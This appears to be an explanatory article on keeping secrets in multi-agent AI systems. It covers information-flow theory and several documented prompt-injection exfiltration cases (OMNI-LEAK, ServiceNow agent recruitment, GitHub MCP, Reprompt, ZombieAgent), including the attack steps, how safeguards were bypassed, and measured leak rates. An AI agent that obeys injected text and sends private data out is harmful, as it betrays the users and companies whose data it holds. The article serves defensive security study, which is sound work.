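# Keeping secrets in multi-agent AI systems when a tool or subagent is compromised

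## What it means for a system of agents to keep a secret

A multi-agent AI system is software in which several language models divide a task and pass one another the results. Each model works as an agent, which means it repeatedly reads what has happened so far, chooses an action, and reads the outcome. Agents act by calling tools, which are programs or outside services such as a database, a mailer or a web search. One agent, the orchestrator, usually splits the task and hands out the parts. An agent that receives a part, from the orchestrator or from another agent, is a subagent. Companies connect these systems to their own records so that the agents can look up the information they need, and confidential data then passes through whichever agents and tools handle the task.

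A system of agents keeps a secret if the information reaches only the people and programs entitled to it. This is hard when an attacker controls one of the agents or tools. Computer scientists have studied a closely related problem, programs that leak data to other programs, since the 1970s, and many of their definitions also apply to agents. Language models add a further difficulty because a sentence on a web page can change what an agent does.

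### One request, followed through the system

As an example, an invented company has an assistant made up of an orchestrator, a database agent, a web research agent and a mail agent. The secret is the company's sales total for the quarter just ended, 41.7 million euros, which the finance team knows and the public does not. A finance manager asks the assistant to compare that total with the latest published figures of two competitors and mail the comparison to the finance director.

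Where the total goes depends on what each agent reads. An agent's context window is the text its model can read in one call: the developer's standing instructions, the request, messages from other agents, and the tool results so far. The model usually retains nothing between calls, so the program around it resends all of that text each time. Anything that enters the context window therefore stays available to the agent until the task ends or the program trims the text.

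| Step | What happens | New copy of the sales total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The orchestrator asks the database agent for the total | None |
| 2 | The database agent runs a query and reads the result | Database agent's context window |
| 3 | The database agent reports back | Orchestrator's context window |
| 4 | The orchestrator asks the web research agent for the competitors' figures and mentions the company's own, as background | Web research agent's context window |
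| 5 | The web research agent searches for firms "with sales near 41.7 million" | Search company's servers |
| 6 | The web research agent reads some pages and reports the competitors' figures | None |
| 7 | The orchestrator writes the comparison and passes it on | Mail agent's context window |
| 8 | The mail agent calls the mailer | Mail server; director's inbox |
| 9 | The orchestrator saves a note for next quarter, and a logging program stores the whole exchange | Memory store; log |

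Nine copies now exist outside the database, and the manager asked for only one of them. Every agent, tool, memory store or log with a readable copy holds the secret. If another company hosts the models, it also receives the total whenever the total is in a call's context window. All these copies were made without an attacker. The search company has one on its servers because the orchestrator passed along a lot of background and the web research agent wrote a detailed query.

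Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, that confidentiality can fail during a run even when the final answer looks safe. They count a breach whenever protected information reaches an unauthorised participant, group of participants, service or observer. Protected information can include the agents' prompts, the list of tools and even the pattern of who talks to whom. Pieces of information that are harmless separately can also reveal a secret when combined. For example, an outsider who learns from one agent that sales rose by four percent can calculate the new total if an old press release gives the previous figure.

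### Why text can take over an agent

Prompt injection is text placed in data that an agent reads, written so that the agent obeys it as an instruction. Suppose one of the pages in step 6 contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any assistant that reads it to look up its own company's sales and include them in a request to a certain address. A human reader would not see the instruction, and would dismiss it if she did, but the web research agent may follow it.

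The reason is that a model receives the developer's instructions, the manager's request and the text of the web page as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), and processes every token with the same computation. Developers insert markers that show where each segment begins, and train models to give the developer's and the user's segments more weight than retrieved text. This training makes a model less likely to obey the wrong segment, but nothing in the model's design prevents it from doing so.

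Databases once had a similar weakness, but a program can now send a command with gaps in it and send the values separately, so the database engine never reads a value as part of the command. Language models have no such separate channel, and it is hard to see how a general assistant could work if its data channel were completely inert, because data often has to influence what an agent does. For example, a page that explains how to file an expense claim is data, but an agent that files the claim has to follow it. A builder therefore does better to assume that some agent will eventually obey hostile text, and to work out what could happen when it does.

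The planted line may affect more than the agent that read the page. If the web research agent copies it into its report, the orchestrator receives it as a message from one of its own subagents.

### What the attacker controls

How much of the secret stays protected depends on what the attacker can access or control. Yang and colleagues distinguish four starting positions. An external adversary (A1) controls content or services outside the system. A user-level adversary (A2) acts through an authorised user interface. A member adversary (A3) controls one or more of the participating agents. An infrastructure adversary (A4) controls shared components such as the coordinator, the message router, the state store or the defences. The table lists these positions alongside a scale that grades attackers by what they currently control.

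| The attacker controls | What that gives the attacker | What can still stay secret | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in a source | A choice of words that an agent will read | Everything, as long as no agent acts on the text | A1; A2 if the text comes in as user input |
| A hijacked agent | All that is in the agent's context window, and every power the agent has | Data that never enters that context window, and data that the surrounding program refuses to send | Starts at A1 or A2, then has much of the reach of A3 |
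| A malicious tool | Every input sent to the tool, and a free choice of what it returns | Data that no agent sends to the tool | A1 for an outside service; A3 if it takes part as a member |
| The orchestrator or the policy engine | All traffic through the orchestrator, or the checks themselves | What an independent, intact mechanism still guards | A4 |

A hijacked agent is one whose code is intact but whose choices an attacker steers through prompt injection. Defence is still possible because the model only produces text, and the intact software around it turns some of that text into actions. That software can refuse to send mail to an unknown address, whatever text the model produces. A reference monitor is a small, trusted program that controls actions in this way, placed so that no agent can act without going through it.

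When a tool is malicious, the check has to happen before the call, because the attacker runs the tool and the company can't enforce its rules on the sales total once it arrives there. The attacker also controls the text the tool returns, and can use it to try to hijack the calling agent and obtain data that nobody meant the tool to have.

The orchestrator and the policy engine (the program that decides which actions to allow) share a row because everything passes through both, but a compromised orchestrator is much less serious than a compromised policy engine. Since the orchestrator is a language model, an attacker can hijack it with text, without breaking into a machine. A policy engine made of ordinary code would still block the forbidden message. If the attacker controls the engine, the company has to rely on protections that don't depend on it, such as the database's own permissions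 or encryption with a key that the assistant never holds.

The two schemes match only loosely, and Yang and colleagues warn that position alone does not determine capability. They say a threat model also has to name what the adversary can alter, how long the adversary persists, and which property of which party needs protection. A2 has no row above because it may involve no compromised part, as when an employee from another department simply asks the assistant for the total.

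The paper's map of the evidence has a relevant gap, since its typical leakage paths begin with users, members or infrastructure. External text appears mainly in other paths, where it spreads between agents or reaches one with privileged tools. The paper describes how such failures could chain together until protected information gets out, but notes that this chain is a synthesis across papers and that no single study demonstrates all of it. It also separates containment from recovery, since stopping the spread does not undo effects already copied elsewhere. Recovery is even harder for a secret, because deleting the company's own memory store does not make an outsider forget a number.

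### Who may open a file, and where its contents go next

Most companies protect their data with access control. They keep a list of who may open a file or query a table, and the system checks each request against it. In the run above, the database agent is allowed to read sales data, the web research agent to search the web, and the mail agent to send mail, so every request passes its check, yet the total still leaves the company.

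Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that access checks restrict the release of information "but not its propagation". One could try granting access only to programs that will not pass the data on, but access control cannot tell which programs those are. Encryption and firewalls have a similar limit. Encryption protects the total on its way from the database agent to the orchestrator, but it gives no assurance about what the orchestrator does after decrypting it.

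Information-flow control tracks where data came from and who may read it, and checks both before the data moves on. Its long-standing aim is confinement, which Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines as letting a borrowed program have access to data while "ensuring that the program cannot release the information". A tool or subagent from an outside supplier is a borrowed program in this sense.

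David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote the best-known early rules in 1973, to formalise how the US Defense Department handles classified documents. Each file has a level, such as secret or unclassified, and each user or process has a clearance. A process may not read a file above its clearance or write to a file below it. The ban on writing down is needed because a cleared user's software may leak secrets even if the user would not. A program that contains hostile code could read a secret file and copy the contents into a public one, and the rule stops the copy without anyone having to find the code. Applied to the assistant, the rule would stop a database agent cleared for sales data from writing to a public search engine, whatever text had caused its model to try. Bell and LaPadula exempted certain "trusted subjects" from the rule, because some restricted information, such as quarterly results,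 eventually has to be published.

### Four labels and a lattice

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) replaced the single ranking of security levels with a lattice, which is a more general structure. The paper mentions a result by Harrison and colleagues that, in a system that describes permissions with an access matrix, it may in general be undecidable whether a right will leak to a given process. Denning looked for restrictions under which security would be easy to decide.

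Her model gives each piece of data a class, here a label, and defines two things on the labels. A relation A → B holds when information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. An operation A ⊕ B, the join, gives the label of anything computed from data labelled A and data labelled B. One of her examples uses medical, financial and criminal records. With just two properties, sales and payroll, the company gets four labels:

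```
          {sales, payroll}
           /            \
      {sales}        {payroll}
           \            /
                { }
```

Information may flow upwards along the lines and nowhere else. In symbols, A → B when B contains every property in A, and the join is simply the union. A competitor's published revenue has the empty label { }, the sales total has {sales}, and the wage bill has {payroll}. The comparison that the manager asked for combines the total with published revenue, so its label is {sales} ⊕ { } = {sales}, and it may go to a director cleared for sales. If the orchestrator decides to add a line on sales per euro of wages, the label becomes {sales} ⊕ {payroll} = {sales, payroll}, and the mail may no longer go to someone cleared for sales alone. Neither {sales} nor {payroll} flows to the other, which a single ladder from public to secret cannot express. (Many systems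 write a label as the set of people who may read the data. Combining data then means taking the readers common to both sets, and the picture is otherwise the same.)

The join has to be the *least* label above both inputs. If it weren't above both, a program could weaken the label on data by computing with it. Adding zero to the sales total, for example, would produce the same number under a weaker label. The join should be no higher than necessary because any place that is allowed to receive each input separately can combine them anyway.

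Denning also requires the relation to be transitive. If the database agent may tell the orchestrator, and the orchestrator may tell the mail agent, then the database agent may in effect tell the mail agent, and a policy that denied this would contradict itself. Because the relation is transitive, any sequence of steps respects it if each step does, so a monitor can check one message at a time. This depends on the label staying with the data, and an agent can easily lose the label when it summarizes the data.

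Some flows involve no copying. Denning's example is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b was not zero before, checking b afterwards shows whether a was zero, even when the assignment never ran. Denning calls this an implicit flow. The same thing happens in the assistant if the orchestrator has instructions to search for restructuring consultants when sales fall below 40 million. The search query doesn't contain the sales figure, but whoever sees the query learns something about it. A system that tries to catch such flows while the program runs has to treat everything that follows a secret-dependent choice as secret too. Labels then become more restrictive and never less so, until the results are too restricted to use. Sabelfeld and Myers call this label creep, and an agent that has read the sales total even once is clearly prone to it.

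### Noninterference, or the test of two runs

Labels are a mechanism, and a mechanism needs a statement of what it should achieve. Noninterference supplies one: changing the secret changes nothing that an unauthorised observer can see. To apply it, imagine running the assistant twice. The request, the web pages and all other inputs are identical, but the database contains 41.7 million in one run and 38.2 million in the other. Write obs(x, s) for everything the observer sees when the ordinary inputs are x and the secret is s. The system satisfies noninterference for that observer if

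obs(x, s) = obs(x, s′) for every x and every pair of secrets s and s′.

When the search company is the observer, the query in step 5 fails the test because its wording differs between the runs. The search for consultants also fails because it happens in only one run. A query for the competitors' results passes if its wording is the same in both runs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the test for them compares the probabilities of what the observer might see.

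*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced the idea in terms of users and commands. Let w be any sequence of commands from all users, and let P(w) be the same sequence with group G's commands removed. Group G does not interfere with group G′ if every user in G′ sees the same output after w as after P(w). This version removes the confidential group's commands, while the two-run version varies a confidential value. The paper leaves some problems outside the definition, including user authentication and what people can infer from information they are entitled to have.

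Because the definition compares runs, it cannot be proved to hold from a log of one run. Sabelfeld and Myers likewise treat a program's confidentiality as a property of the set of its possible executions. Whether the definition holds also depends on what the observer can measure. If the search company can time the queries, and the orchestrator takes longer over bad results than over good ones, then obs should include the timing, and the system may fail the definition because of timing alone.

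Noninterference is often a stricter standard for whole systems than anyone wants. A reply such as "sales met the target" depends on the secret, but the company may have good reason to give it to a bank before publication day or to an investor afterward. Deliberately releasing such information to readers whom the label excludes is called declassification, and it needs its own rules.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

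A system can also reduce what there is to leak by following least privilege, the rule that each part gets only the data and powers its task needs. In Saltzer and Schroeder's original wording, every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (quoted in Levchenko's 2017 course slides, *Principles*). The rule mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. In the example, the web research agent does not need the sales total to find out what competitors earned. If the orchestrator had left the total out of the instruction in step 4, the planted line on the web page could still have hijacked the agent, but the agent would have had no sales total to send.

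The mail agent is a harder case because its task requires both the comparison and the power to send it somewhere. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how such a combination went wrong at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

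Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its home directory and the user who invoked it, but no way to specify which authority it meant to use for which file. His remedy is the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and authorises its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no capability for the billing file could not give it one. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined programs free from this kind of attack and related the definition to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether data from an untrusted source can influence what it should not.

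A mail agent that acts on a planted instruction is also a confused deputy, because it has the company's authority to send mail but takes its directions partly from a stranger. It is worse off than the compiler in one respect, because its context window mixes the manager's instructions with the web page's text, while the compiler's two file names sat in separate places. Capabilities help if software outside the model grants them. An agent with a capability to mail only the director cannot write to the attacker, however the attacker phrases the request. Capabilities do not help if the agent legitimately holds both the sales total and a route to the public.

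Yang and colleagues describe the same pattern across several agents in work on control-flow hijacking. External content enters the system, trusted agents relay it, and it reaches an agent that can run code or send mail. Each handoff can look valid to the receiving agent, and the violation shows up only when someone traces the instruction's origin and the authority behind it across the whole run.

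## How a compromised tool or subagent gets a secret out

To trace a leak, one follows the hostile text on its way into the system and the secret on its way out. The two meet in some agent's context window. Four questions map the possible routes through a given system:

1. Where can an outsider put text that an agent will read?
2. Which agent reads it, and whose permissions does that agent have at the time?
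3. How can the secret reach that agent, or another agent that acts on its messages?
4. What can any of these agents send, write or request that the outsider can see?

If the company assistant's orchestrator mentioned the sales total to the web research agent, the planted line on the web page can cause a leak without involving any other agent. The web research agent only has to request a web address that contains the figure.

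If the orchestrator left the total out, the attack takes more steps. The web research agent repeats the planted line in its report. The orchestrator mistakes the line for part of the findings, asks the database agent for the total, and tells the mail agent to send it to an address given in the report. Any of these agents could refuse, but the later ones see only a request from another part of their own system, not the web page.

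### One database field and three agents

Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, built a system with the longer kind of route and measured how often the attack succeeded. An orchestrator directed two subagents. An SQL agent turned plain questions into queries in SQL, the standard language for databases, and a notification agent wrote and sent email. The database described a company's employees and had a public table and a private table that contained social security numbers.

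The system also had access control, which many earlier experiments left out. The SQL agent's permissions depended on who was using the assistant. If the user lacked the required privilege, the agent could not read the private table or even find out that it existed. An attacker without that privilege therefore could not get the numbers by asking for them, however clever the request, because access did not depend on the model's judgement.

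The same rule opened the private table whenever a privileged user asked a question, and the attack made use of this in five steps:

1. The attacker puts instructions into a text field of the public table, the one for department names.
2. A privileged user asks an ordinary question, and the SQL agent reads the field while looking for the answer.
3. The SQL agent obeys the instructions and fetches the social security numbers, which this user's permissions allow.
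4. The SQL agent returns the numbers to the orchestrator, along with a direction to forward them to a certain email address.
5. The orchestrator passes the job to the notification agent, which sends the mail.

No step breaks an access rule. The SQL agent can't send email and has no information about the notification agent, but the orchestrator can call both and acts on the SQL agent's reply. Naik and colleagues don't specify how the text gets into the field, but they suggest it could come from an entry-level employee who can edit the public table or a customer whose complaint goes into a database automatically.

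The team wrote ten injections for the measurements. Some contained a claim that the user's request could not proceed until the numbers had been sent, some imitated company policy, some prescribed a format for the answer, and one combined these approaches. Each injection had an explicit version, for an attacker who knows the layout of the database, and an implicit version, for one who does not. The team ran each version ten times with every combination of five harmless questions and three database sizes, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a success only if exactly the right numbers reached the right address, so partial leaks and misdirected mail counted as failures.

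The main result is the expected number of queries per successful attack, which is the number of runs divided by the number of successes, rounded up. The three figures in each cell below are for tables of 5, 20 and 100 rows.

| Model running all the agents | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6, 4, 6 | 7, 7, 9 |
| gpt-4.1 | 23, 17, 18 | 42, 34, 56 |
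| gemini-2.5-flash | 17, 17, 9 | 18, 20, 14 |
| o4-mini | 500, none, none | none |
| claude-sonnet-4 | none | none |

(In the paper, the captions above these figures mention only the SQL agent, but the figures match the appendix's results for the system with both subagents. The appendix has 13 where the table above has 9. The paper's breakdown by type of injection fits 9.)

Each figure summarises 500 runs, so o4-mini leaked once in 3,000 runs and claude-sonnet-4 never did. The true leak rate for claude-sonnet-4 could still be above zero. If the runs were independent, a model that leaks once per thousand runs on average would have about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a leak. The tests also used ten injections fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep rewriting the text until it works.

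Hiding the database's layout gave little protection. It roughly doubled or tripled the number of queries needed against gpt-4.1 and made less difference for gemini-2.5-flash. Database size had no consistent effect on the success rate, but a successful attack on the largest database released a hundred social security numbers instead of five.

### When a resistant model leaks

Claude-sonnet-4 looks safe in the table, and in its logs it called the injected text malicious and ignored it. But in another part of the experiment, Naik and colleagues removed the notification agent, so the attacker could no longer receive the numbers by email. The injections, otherwise almost identical in wording, now asked the SQL agent to copy the numbers from the private table into the public one. With an orchestrator and an SQL agent, claude-sonnet-4 then leaked once in every 9 to 12 queries when the attacker knew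 the layout, and once in every 78 to 500 when the attacker did not. Naik and colleagues suggest that the model's training taught it to recognise phishing with suspicious email addresses, though they have not tested this. If they are right, the model resisted the email injections because they looked like phishing, and a builder who tests only the email route will miss leaks through the shared table.

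When the team used claude-sonnet-4 as the orchestrator and gpt-4.1-mini as both subagents, the system leaked once in every 6 to 16 queries, across all database sizes and both versions of the injections. That is not much better than the rate with gpt-4.1-mini alone. The SQL agent's paraphrase of the injected instruction no longer looked hostile, so the orchestrator had nothing suspicious to detect. When gpt-4.1-mini directed claude-sonnet-4 subagents instead, four of the six combinations of database size and version produced no leak, and the other two took 84 and 250 queries to produce one.

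The test used only one pair of models, but the result has a plausible explanation that doesn't depend on which models were used. The first agent to read hostile text sees the original, while every later agent sees a retelling. Companies often assign cheap models to routine work such as reading tickets and web pages and keep the strong model for planning, which was the worse of the two arrangements in this experiment.

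When the team gave the orchestrator two more subagents, one for reports and one for calendars, some models leaked more often and others less often. How often a model leaked when working alone was a poor predictor of how often it leaked in a group.

### From a rate to a risk

If each query leaks with probability p, and queries are independent, the chance of at least one leak in n queries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

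Naik and colleagues point out that a leak rate of 1 in 500 could produce a leak within five days at a company of 100 people. This assumes that everyone asks one question a day, and that every question comes from someone with access to the private table and leads an agent to the poisoned field. After five days and 500 questions, the chance of a leak would be about 63 percent. All five test questions were about departments, and the injection was in the department field, so the measured rates apply to questions of that sort. A leak would take longer at a company where few people have access to the private table or where agents rarely read the poisoned field.

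Users might notice a problem in the meantime, because the injections also made ordinary answers less accurate. On the largest database, gpt-4.1 answered 92 percent of questions correctly without an injection and between 62 and 65 percent with one.

All five models date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. The figures are therefore better evidence about the effects of system design, such as which agent reads the hostile text first and which exits data can leave through, than about how often a current model would obey that text. To measure the current rate, a builder has to run injections against the models, tools and exits that the system will use.

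### Text that decides which agent acts next

In an ordinary program, the programmer fixes the control flow, which is the order in which the parts run. In a multi-agent system, the models decide much of that order as they work, based on the text they read. In a control-flow hijacking attack, hostile text changes which agent acts next and what it has to do.

*Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, credits the discovery of the attack to Triedman and colleagues, who used it in 2025 to run code of their choice on several multi-agent systems. According to the post, the attack worked in different domains and with different arrangements of agents, even when the individual agents had strong defences against prompt injection, and even when an agent explicitly recognised the text as unsafe. An agent can spot an attack without stopping it because, if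 it reports "this page contains the following dangerous instruction", it still passes the instruction to the next agent. This may not explain every case.

In the simplest of a set of small demonstrations by Trail of Bits, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise a web page, and the orchestrator gives the job to a web agent. Instructions on the page lead the web agent to pass code to a code agent, which runs it. If the code agent can read a secret and reach the network, a few lines of code are enough to send the secret out.

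Another demonstration spreads a theft over three web pages. The first page leads the web agent to save a false user preference for handing over any code it finds. The second contains private medical records, which enter the agent's context window during normal work. The third contains an unfinished piece of code. The web agent completes the code using the records and, following the saved preference, passes it to the code agent, which sends the data out. A filter that checked each page separately would not find the whole attack in any of them.

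Loops between agents add more routes. In a third demonstration, the code agent can create web pages and the web agent can visit them, so the output of one hijacked step becomes hostile input for the next. The firm also tried a system that ran a security check on all text from the web. The attack got past it because the instructions were in the web address the user supplied, which the check did not cover. None of these demonstrations has a reported success rate, so they show which routes exist but not how often an attacker could use them. As a remedy, Trail of Bits prefers to have software outside the models check the chain of commands before anything runs.

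### Agents recruited through a support ticket

A similar attack worked on a commercial product. ServiceNow sells companies software for support tickets and internal records, and its Now Assist feature adds AI agents that can find and call on one another. Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security company AppOmni, set up an account that could file tickets but not read anyone else's. He filed a ticket with instructions in its description.

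An administrator's request then led an agent to read the ticket. This agent categorised tickets and had no means of doing what the text asked, but the text also told it to look for other agents that could. ServiceNow's orchestrator found one that manages records. This second agent opened a ticket that Costello's account could not read and copied its contents into the ticket he had filed, where he could see them. In other tests, he got agents to give administrator rights to an account, or to send data out by email where the system had a mail connection.

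The agents could do this because, by default, they ran with the permissions of the person who started the conversation. That was the administrator, who had many more permissions than the person who wrote the ticket. Hardy's compiler went wrong in much the same way. Three other defaults helped the attack: the available language models supported discovery between agents, the software automatically put agents from the same channel into one team, and each newly published agent was visible to the others. ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

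ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reported in early 2026 that the company had called it "as designed", updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default. Costello does not claim to have found a programming error either. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, quotes him calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options".

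The vendor's position has some merit, since customers are paying for agents that specialise and call on one another. Customers can also require a person to approve each sensitive action, and AppOmni notes that the attack succeeds only where tools run without such approval. Costello told AdExchanger that a person in the loop is the only real fix, but admitted that this would undercut the automation. He thinks customers should at least have to switch the feature on themselves. The vendor will not patch something it regards as a feature, so companies that use the product have to find and change the settings themselves.

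### Honest tools and hostile ones

A tool can be part of a leak even if the attacker doesn't control it. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this with GitHub, where programmers store projects in public or private repositories. Agents can use GitHub through a connector built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for calling outside tools. Anyone can file an issue, usually a bug report, on a public repository.

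The researchers created a demonstration account with public and private repositories and filed an issue on a public one that contained hostile instructions. They played the owner and asked an agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the instructions, fetched information from the private repositories, and put it into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The information included the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to another continent, and a salary.

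The agent ran on Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. The connector worked as intended, yet it supplied the hostile text, the private data and a way to send that data out. Invariant Labs argues that GitHub could not have fixed the problem by changing its server. By default, the agent's software asked the user to confirm each tool call, but many users approve every call in advance through a setting and stop watching.

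A secret gets out in fewer steps when the attacker controls a tool. Suppose the company assistant converts currencies with an outside service that the attacker runs. If the orchestrator uses it to convert the sales total to dollars, it sends the total to the attacker in an ordinary call, without any injection. If the orchestrator sends only the competitors' figures, the attacker can request the company's own figure in an error message, and the orchestrator may send it.

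Trail of Bits demonstrated the second method with a tool whose name suggested it made web results safe. The web agent used it readily, and the tool added hostile instructions to its output when certain content appeared. An attacker can also put instructions in a tool's description, which an agent reads while choosing among tools. Or the attacker can offer a harmless tool and change it once people rely on it.

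In *Reprompt* (2026), the security company Varonis used its own server in nearly the same way against the personal version of Microsoft Copilot. A link to Copilot can contain a question, which Copilot treats as though the user had typed it. The researchers put instructions in such a link, and after the user clicked it once, Copilot began requesting addresses on their server, with details about the user in the addresses.

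Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from such requests, but it covered only the first one. The researchers had Copilot repeat its requests, and the second went out with the data intact. Each reply from the server also contained the next instruction, which could depend on what Copilot had already sent. The server received the user's name, then a location, then a summary of the last conversation, and this could continue after the user had closed the chat. Inspecting the original link would not have revealed the later questions. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by January 2026, and Varonis reports that it did not affect business customers on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

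Reprompt involved a single assistant, but the gap in that assistant's safeguard matters more in a system of agents, which may send dozens of requests for one task. A check has to cover all of those requests and look at more than the content of each one. The Hacker News describes an attack on ChatGPT, called ZombieAgent, in which the attacker supplies a list of ready-made web addresses, one for each letter and digit, and the hijacked assistant spells out the data by visiting them in order. Sending the sales total, 41.7, would take four visits if the list included an address for the decimal point, and a filter that searched each request for the figure would not find it.

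AppOmni, Invariant Labs and Varonis all sell security products, so they benefit if such attacks sound alarming. All three describe demonstrations by researchers, and none reports a theft by a real attacker. But each gives enough detail for others to check the steps, and Microsoft and ServiceNow both responded to the findings.

### Access, hostile text and a way out

These routes all combine three capabilities that the software developer Simon Willison warns against putting together in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025): access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can influence, and the ability to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read the attacker's instruction, fetch the secret and send it out. Willison lists products where researchers found such leaks, from ChatGPT in 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. Vendors fixed most of the leaks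 promptly, usually by blocking the channel that carried the data out.

It is hard to list every way a secret can get out, however. Willison mentions requests to other services, images that load from an outside address, and links that a user might click. The ServiceNow ticket and the GitHub pull request belong on the list too, since an attacker can read them without anything leaving the product. Willison also points out that a user who connects tools from different vendors can combine the three capabilities even if no vendor has done so, and then no single vendor can fix the problem.

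A subagent can supply whichever capability an attack is missing. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a 2025 example involving Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Researchers at PromptArmor hid instructions in a web page that posed as a technical guide. The Gemini model read the page, collected passwords and code from the user's project, and sent them out by having a browser subagent visit a malicious site.

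For this reason, checking each agent separately is not enough. The company assistant's agents compare as follows:

| Agent | Access to the sales total | Exposure to outsiders' text | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database agent | By query | Only if a table contains such text, for example customer comments | Through the orchestrator |
| Web research agent | If the orchestrator mentions the total | Web pages | Searches and page requests |
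| Orchestrator | From the database agent | The web research agent's report | Through the mail agent or the web research agent |
| Mail agent | In the comparison | Through the orchestrator's message | Mail |

A secret can leak through the database agent even though that agent cannot reach the internet. The SQL agent in OMNI-LEAK couldn't reach it either. A leak is possible when a chain of messages connects hostile text to an agent with access to the secret, and connects that agent to a way to send data out. In the company assistant, every agent exchanges messages with the orchestrator, so such chains exist even if no single agent has all three capabilities.

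A malicious tool provides both the hostile text and a way to send the secret out, so the system only has to provide access to the secret for the attack to work.

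## Finding every copy of a secret and estimating its exposure

A route out of the system is dangerous only if the secret lies somewhere along it. The company assistant made nine copies of the sales total in a single run, and a builder who checked only the finished email would have found only one. Finding the other eight takes a systematic search. The builder can then use the list of copies to estimate roughly how likely the secret is to get out and to decide which copy to deal with first.

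### Seven places to look

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) divides the traffic in a multi-agent system into seven channels, numbered C1 to C7. The channels make a convenient checklist, and they cover all nine copies of the sales total.

| Channel | In the company assistant | Holders |
|---|---|---|
| Final output (C1) | The comparison that the finance director receives | Director's inbox |
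| Messages between agents (C2) | The database agent's report, the instruction to the web research agent, the text for the mail agent | Orchestrator, web research agent, mail agent |
| Tool inputs (C3) | The search query and the call to the mailer | Search company, mail server |
| Tool outputs (C4) | The result of the database query | Database agent |
| Shared memory (C5) | The note for next quarter | Memory store, and any agent that reads the note later |
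| Logs (C6) | The stored exchange | Log, and anyone who can open it |
| Artifacts (C7) | None in this run, but a saved spreadsheet would count | File store |

The list leaves out some holders of the secret. The assistant's own records may not show copies sent to a company that hosts the models, and backups of the memory store and the log contain more copies.

To fill in such a table for a real system, a builder can take the following steps:

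1. In a test copy of the system, replace the secret with an invented value that occurs nowhere else, such as sales of 38,417,206 euros.
2. Run the tasks that people will actually ask for, and record everything that passes through the seven channels.
3. Search the records for the value, including rounded figures and descriptions in words.
4. For each copy, note who can read it, how long it lasts, and whether the task needed it there.
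5. Check where each holder sends its own data, and add those places to the list until nothing new turns up.

A search for the exact figure will miss copies that reword it, such as a message that calls the quarter a tenth better than the last one. El Yagoubi and colleagues sorted 226 leaks by how their software had detected them, and in 184 cases the agent had reworded the information, for example by writing that an account balance exceeded $50,000 instead of giving the amount. This share is only a rough guide, because the main counts below imply thousands of leaks. To catch rewording, the team had a language model judge whether a passage revealed a sensitive field. On a test set, the model missed 7.4 percent of the real leaks and raised a false alarm on 4.8 percent of the harmless passages.

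A search can also miss more copies in some channels than in others. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) tested an early version of a detector that relied on patterns and name recognition. It found 85 percent of account numbers and similar values in messages between agents, but only 39 percent in tool inputs. They also note that the record of a run lists a recipient only for messages between agents and for reads from shared memory. For a log or a saved file, the builder has to work out the readers from the permissions.

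### How often agents pass on too much

El Yagoubi and colleagues used the seven channels to build a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario has a task and a "vault" of sensitive fields, typically 29, and the task needs about three of them. Two experts rated every field, and a field was allowed only if both thought the task probably or definitely required it. Any other vault field that appeared in a channel counted as a leak.

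Five models ran every scenario in two versions, one with a single agent and one with a coordinator and a worker. Timeouts and incomplete records eliminated 21 runs, leaving 4,979 traces, each covering both versions of a scenario.

| Where a field outside the allowed set appeared | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| Single agent, final output | 43.2% |
| Two agents, final output | 27.2% |
| Two agents, messages between them | 68.8% |
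| Two agents, shared memory | 46.7% |
| Two agents, any of these three channels | 68.9% |

Final outputs were cleaner with two agents than with one. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest this may be because the coordinator received a better-structured task, but they did not test that separately. In 41.7 percent of all traces, however, the final output was clean while the messages or the memory contained data outside the allowed set. An audit of final outputs would have missed about 60 percent of the traces that leaked somewhere. The paper gives 41.7 percent as the share of violations such an audit would miss, but that percentage is of all traces, including those without any leak.

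A smaller test of 100 scenarios per model covered tool inputs and logs, which the large test left out. Depending on the model, agents sent unneeded sensitive data to tools in 62 to 86 percent of the scenarios, and the logs contained such data even more often. The logs included the agents' reasoning, where a model may mention a diagnosis that it does not pass on.

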